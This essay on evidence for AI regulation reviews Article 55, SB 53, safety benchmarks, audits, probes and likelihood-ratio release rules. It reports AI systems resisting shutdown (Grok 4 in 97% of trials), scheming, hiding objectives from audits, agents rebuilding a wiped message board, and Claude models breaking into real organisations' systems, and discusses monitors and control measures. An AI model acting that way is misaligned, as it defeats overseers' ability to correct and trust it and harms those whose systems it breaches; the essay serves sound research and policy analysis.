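The European Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict a model's sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. NIST's framework is voluntary.

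These powers work better against a missing document than against an irrelevant test. A regulator can see at once that a developer hasn't published a report, but showing that a test would have missed the failure takes expertise and often access to the model. The reports themselves may not help much. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered various topics. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but only 0.35 for their access and resources, and eight of the reports didn't state their assumptions. Those reports predate the Code and SB 53. *Audit Cards* also found that most of the governance frameworks it reviewed lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

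### 195,000 questions, none about evading oversight

Developers that want to satisfy the Code need tests for the risks it names. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked whether popular benchmarks provide them. They had a language model label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which, if any, of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities each question tested. Human experts had already labeled a sample of 597 questions, and the model's labels agreed well with theirs (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities).

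More than half of the questions counted as tests of hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Another 56,249 tested for discriminatory bias. Only 31 tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five concerned autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research, or whether models would collude with each other.

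Even the counts above zero are too high. Prandi and colleagues count 844 benchmark questions as relevant to loss of control, but 813 of these are about "misalignment", and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model that can define utilitarianism may still deceive the people who supervise it. They also count about 88% of all the questions toward harmful manipulation, largely because they treat any factual question a model might get wrong as a test of hallucination, even though a model can get a fact wrong without manipulating anyone.

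The zeros apply only to those six benchmarks, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledge. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban 2026) repeats the result as if it covered every public benchmark. The choice of benchmarks also affects the low counts. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which might be relevant to automating AI research, and a set of biology tests that their own survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also note that companies commission specialized, often confidential tests from evaluators such as METR. The study therefore shows that a reader who sees only a developer's scores on popular benchmarks learns almost nothing about loss of control, but not that nobody tests for it.

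Researchers have since built many more relevant tests, and a few existed already. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 benchmarks for agents, including six on autonomy and control. RepliBench, from April 2025, has 86 tasks related to self-replication, such as copying a model's weights to another computer and obtaining computing power. SHADE-Arena gives an agent a secret, harmful task while a monitor watches. Another project ran more than 100,000 trials to see whether 13 models would interfere with being shut down, and Grok 4 resisted in 97% of its trials. Several other benchmarks test for collusion.

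All six benchmarks on autonomy and control use simulated or otherwise restricted environments, and their results can depend heavily on details of the setup. In one of them, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, and more oversight sometimes raised the rate. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four other agent benchmarks and found that the safety rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). None of those four benchmarks tests for loss of control, but the result is a reason not to treat any one agent benchmark as a measure of safety in general.

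*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually report how often an agent misbehaves within a fixed number of steps, rather than the risk per attempt. As with the one-hour and 40-hour tasks, an agent that rarely misbehaves in short runs can do so much more often in long ones.

Another shortcut is to test the parts of a dangerous task separately. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates a model's ability to replicate itself by combining its success rates on each step. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on each of five independent steps would complete all five about 33% of the time, but one that always succeeds on four steps and never on the fifth has the same average and would never complete the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar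 pattern in two older models, which did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other tasks relevant to replication.

### Can a test of behavior rule out a hidden objective?

All these benchmarks record what a model does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some claims are beyond the reach of such tests, however good they are. Their argument has four premises:

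1. AI laws and standards increasingly call for evidence about properties such as the absence of hidden objectives.
2. Tests of behavior show only what a model does while evaluators are testing it.
3. A model that hides an objective during a test can leave the same record as a model that has no such objective.
4. Outside evaluators rarely have the access they would need to gather other kinds of evidence.

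Seth and Sankarapu conclude that these laws and standards rely on evidence that can't support the claims. They call this "fragile assurance", and stress that a fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or how biased its answers are.

To support the last premise, they use a scale of access that other researchers had proposed:

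| Level of access | What an evaluator can examine |
|---|---|
| Behavioral | The model's answers and actions |
| Outside-the-box | Documents about how the developer built and tested it |
| Grey-box | Some of its internal workings, such as the numbers it computes while writing an answer |
| White-box | All of its weights, its training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever a government can demand under its legal powers |

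Seth and Sankarapu applied this scale to 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary standards, companies' own safety policies and a vetoed bill. They judged that outsiders could partially check the relevant claims in 16 cases and could not check them with current access in three: SB 53, the vetoed bill that preceded it, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Singapore's AI Verify received the highest rating because it mostly limits itself to properties that tests of behavior can measure. They gave one UN resolution no rating.

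The ratings are less solid than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. They also assign Article 55 and SB 53 the same level of access, behavior plus documents, yet rate one as partially checkable and the other as not. The scale seems to mix up the evidence a law accepts with the evidence needed to prove what they think the law is really about. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how it assessed the risk that a model will evade control, not to prove that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu concede that lawmakers may have chosen to hold companies accountable for their process because full verification is unattainable.

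The premise about hidden objectives is correct for a model that hides them perfectly, because a clean result would be equally likely whether or not the model had them (a likelihood ratio of 1). But audits do catch less skillful models. In the *AuditBench* experiments, the best tool found the hidden behavior in 58% of runs without looking inside the model. If such an audit never flagged a sound model, a clean result would have a ratio of 0.42, which is some evidence that nothing is hidden but far from verification.

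#### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internal workings too. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes to predict, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. In one experiment they cite, probes flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. If a probe with those error rates doesn't flag a response, the likelihood ratio is between about 0.01 and 0.05, which is much stronger evidence than the result of the audit above. But these rates are for single responses in constructed scenarios. A model with a hidden objective could give no deceptive responses in the sample, or could deceive people in a way the probe never learned to recognize.

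Seth and Sankarapu also cite a contest in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals did better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to its data. The result is encouraging, but access to the data may explain part of the advantage.

Critics object that these methods are too immature to put into law. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers have struggled to separate them. Sparse autoencoders, a prominent technique for doing this, have performed worse than simple probes on practical tasks and sometimes worse than random baselines. A company could also train a model to produce good probe results. Regulators would then be relying on assurance that looks more scientific than what it replaced but is still fragile.

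Seth and Sankarapu consider this last point the best objection to their proposal, and they respond by asking for a voluntary trial in which evaluators would combine a probe with two other checks. One changes parts of the model's internal computation to see whether its behavior changes as predicted, and the other compares the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass marks, and the evaluator would publish the result even if the checks failed. Agreement among all three would be more convincing than any one of them, provided they don't share a blind spot. However, Seth and Sankarapu think secure versions of these checks are feasible today only for models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and aspirational for those above 405 billion, so the new evidence would come first for the models that worry regulators least.

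Others argue that a developer should design its systems to stay safe even if the model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu reply that evidence about such controls addresses a different question from the one laws often require developers to answer, and that society needs answers to both. They may be right, but a company that has to decide this month will usually find the question about controls easier to answer. An engineer can test directly whether a database releases a file, as with the salary records, and the result doesn't depend on the model's objective.

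If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Governments could start now, because legally requiring proof that nobody can supply encourages companies to present weak evidence as proof.

### Who has to prove what

When strong evidence isn't available, the consequences depend on who has to provide it. Missing evidence delays a model's release if developers must show that the model is safe, but it delays regulation if governments must show that the model is dangerous.

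Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), warn about the second kind of delay. They value evidence but argue that requiring a very high standard of proof before any regulation leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to put off regulation. AI companies also control much of the information that researchers would need. Casper and his coauthors therefore think regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals that would help.

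In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and a large group of researchers put more emphasis on letting evidence guide policy. They too want policy to generate evidence, for example through testing before release, monitoring of harm afterwards, and legal protection for independent researchers.

The two papers therefore agree about rules that produce information. The harder dispute is over whether to impose costly restrictions before that information is available, and a single standard of proof for every rule won't settle it. Suppose a failure would cost society $1 billion. A reporting rule that costs $2 million and reduces the chance of the failure by a tenth is worth having if that chance is above 2%. A pause that costs $400 million and prevents the failure entirely is worth having only if the chance is above 40%. Weak evidence may justify the reporting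 rule but not the pause. Reporting may also produce the evidence needed to decide whether to pause.

#### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three raters judged each study's construct validity, its coverage of the property, and its external validity. They then combined these ratings with the direction of the findings.

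Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". The evidence on autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the only two studies disagreed, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested) was rated "weakly implausible". No study received the top rating for external validity. In many of the deception studies, for instance, researchers had told the model to pursue a goal at all costs or pushed it toward deception in some other way.

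Uuk and colleagues call evidence "weakly plausible" when it points toward the risk but has serious flaws. The term doesn't estimate how likely the risk is. They warn that regulators who overestimate the risk of loss of control may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure, while those who underestimate it may let safeguards fall behind what the models can do. They add that for the most dangerous properties, no responsible experiment may be realistic enough to earn a high rating. A regulator that waited for such an experiment could end up acting only after the disaster had happened.

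The ratings depend on judgment. Stricter raters would call most of the "weakly plausible" properties "speculative", while more generous raters could move agency and strategic deception up to "highly plausible". The rating for situational awareness could change direction. The review also favored influential studies, so it probably overrepresents striking positive findings.

Its biggest limitation is that Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, and the models in those studies are well behind today's. The verdict on situational awareness already looks doubtful, because in AISI's 2026 experiments GPT-6 Astra usually noticed that its results were fabricated. There have also been real incidents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had been using, the agents built a new one. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched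 about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems.

These incidents have some of the realism that the laboratory studies lacked. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because a search can miss cases and only tests with a route to the internet could have produced such an incident. A UN scientific panel treated the largest incident as an early warning and added that stopping it did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems. The panel is right, because a failure that people can stop may be quite different from one that they can't.

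### How much evidence is enough?

Kaur gives a rule that makes the argument about the burden of proof more precise for a single release. The rule depends on two numbers. The first is the loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. The second is the prior odds, which are the odds before the test that the model is unsafe.

Releasing the model is the better choice if the expected cost of a missed failure is no greater than the expected cost of a needless delay. With a loss ratio of 100, this means that the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 100 after the test. Since those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, the result is strong enough if its likelihood ratio is no higher than:

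1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

The rule also applies to the buyer who was choosing between two tests. One in five systems on that market was faulty, so without any test, buying made sense only if missing a fault was no more than four times as bad as rejecting a sound system. A pass on test A leaves that limit at about four times, while a pass on test B raises it to 32.

For a model release, Kaur works through a case with even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many, 915 prompts without a failure are enough. If the unsafe rate is 0.01%, the developer needs 92,097, also without a failure. The table applies the same formula to other prior odds, with the same loss ratio.

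| Chance that the model is unsafe, before the test | Required likelihood ratio | Clean prompts needed if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time | Clean prompts needed if it fails 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 2 | 201 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 478 | 48,156 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 915 | 92,097 |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 1,351 | 136,038 |

The prior odds reflect who bears the burden of proof. A regulator who presumes that a model is unsafe starts near the bottom of the table, while a developer who is 99% sure that its model is safe needs almost no testing. They could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model. The developer should therefore have to justify its starting belief, for instance with the record of similar models.

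The loss ratio matters just as much, and the developer may count only its own share of the losses. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would cost society $1 billion, of which the company would pay $10 million. Suppose also that a needless delay would cost $10 million. The loss ratio is then 100 for society and 1 for the company. With even prior odds, the company could release the model without any test and still follow the rule. This is a good reason for regulators to set the loss ratio, or at least to require companies to publish theirs.

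These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent and represent real use. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the 915 becomes roughly 3,100. The numbers also depend on setting the acceptable failure rate at half the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate were 0.01% and the acceptable rate one hundredth of that, the 92,097 would fall to about 46,500, which is still a very large test.

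Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a similar rule for decisions about AI in general. They would act only if confidence in the decision exceeds a threshold set in advance according to the stakes, though they don't require a numerical probability. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomized rollout and logs every case in which a doctor overrules it. The other let doctors use it when they liked and recorded only the accuracy. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the system.

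A threshold fixed in advance doesn't help, though, if the company can still adjust its prior odds after seeing the result.

### When no feasible test is enough

A developer that can't run 92,097 independent prompts has several options. One is to look for a test that distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If a red-team campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, three independent campaigns that find nothing have a likelihood ratio of 1/729, well below the 0.01 required. Somebody has to measure the 90% and the 10%, but that may take much less work than running another 90,000 prompts.

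The developer can also reduce the harm a missed failure would do. Suppose it adds a monitor that prevents 90% of the damage from an unsafe model without making the model less useful. The loss ratio falls from 100 to 10, and the number of clean prompts needed falls from 92,097 to 46,049. The developer then needs evidence that the monitor works, but it can often test this directly by planting failures for the monitor to catch. Releasing the model to only 5% of users reduces the expected harm but also the benefit, so the loss ratio stays the same unless the developer would catch the failure before expanding the release.

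Hidden objectives are harder. With even prior odds, the audit with a ratio of 0.42 would justify a release only if missing a hidden objective were no more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless delay. For a model that could sabotage its developer's research, missing one is surely much worse than that. Repeating the audit won't help if the model passes for the same reason each time. The developer can instead limit what the model can do, for example by denying it access to its own weights or requiring a person to approve its changes to security software. The developer then has to show that those limits hold, which its engineers can test.

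If none of this brings the evidence up to the threshold, the rule is to delay. Srivastava and Sah would also let an organization record that it can't yet justify either choice. That is better than pretending it can, but the model will still be either in use or not in the meantime, so the record should include which it is, who accepted the risk, and what result would change the decision.
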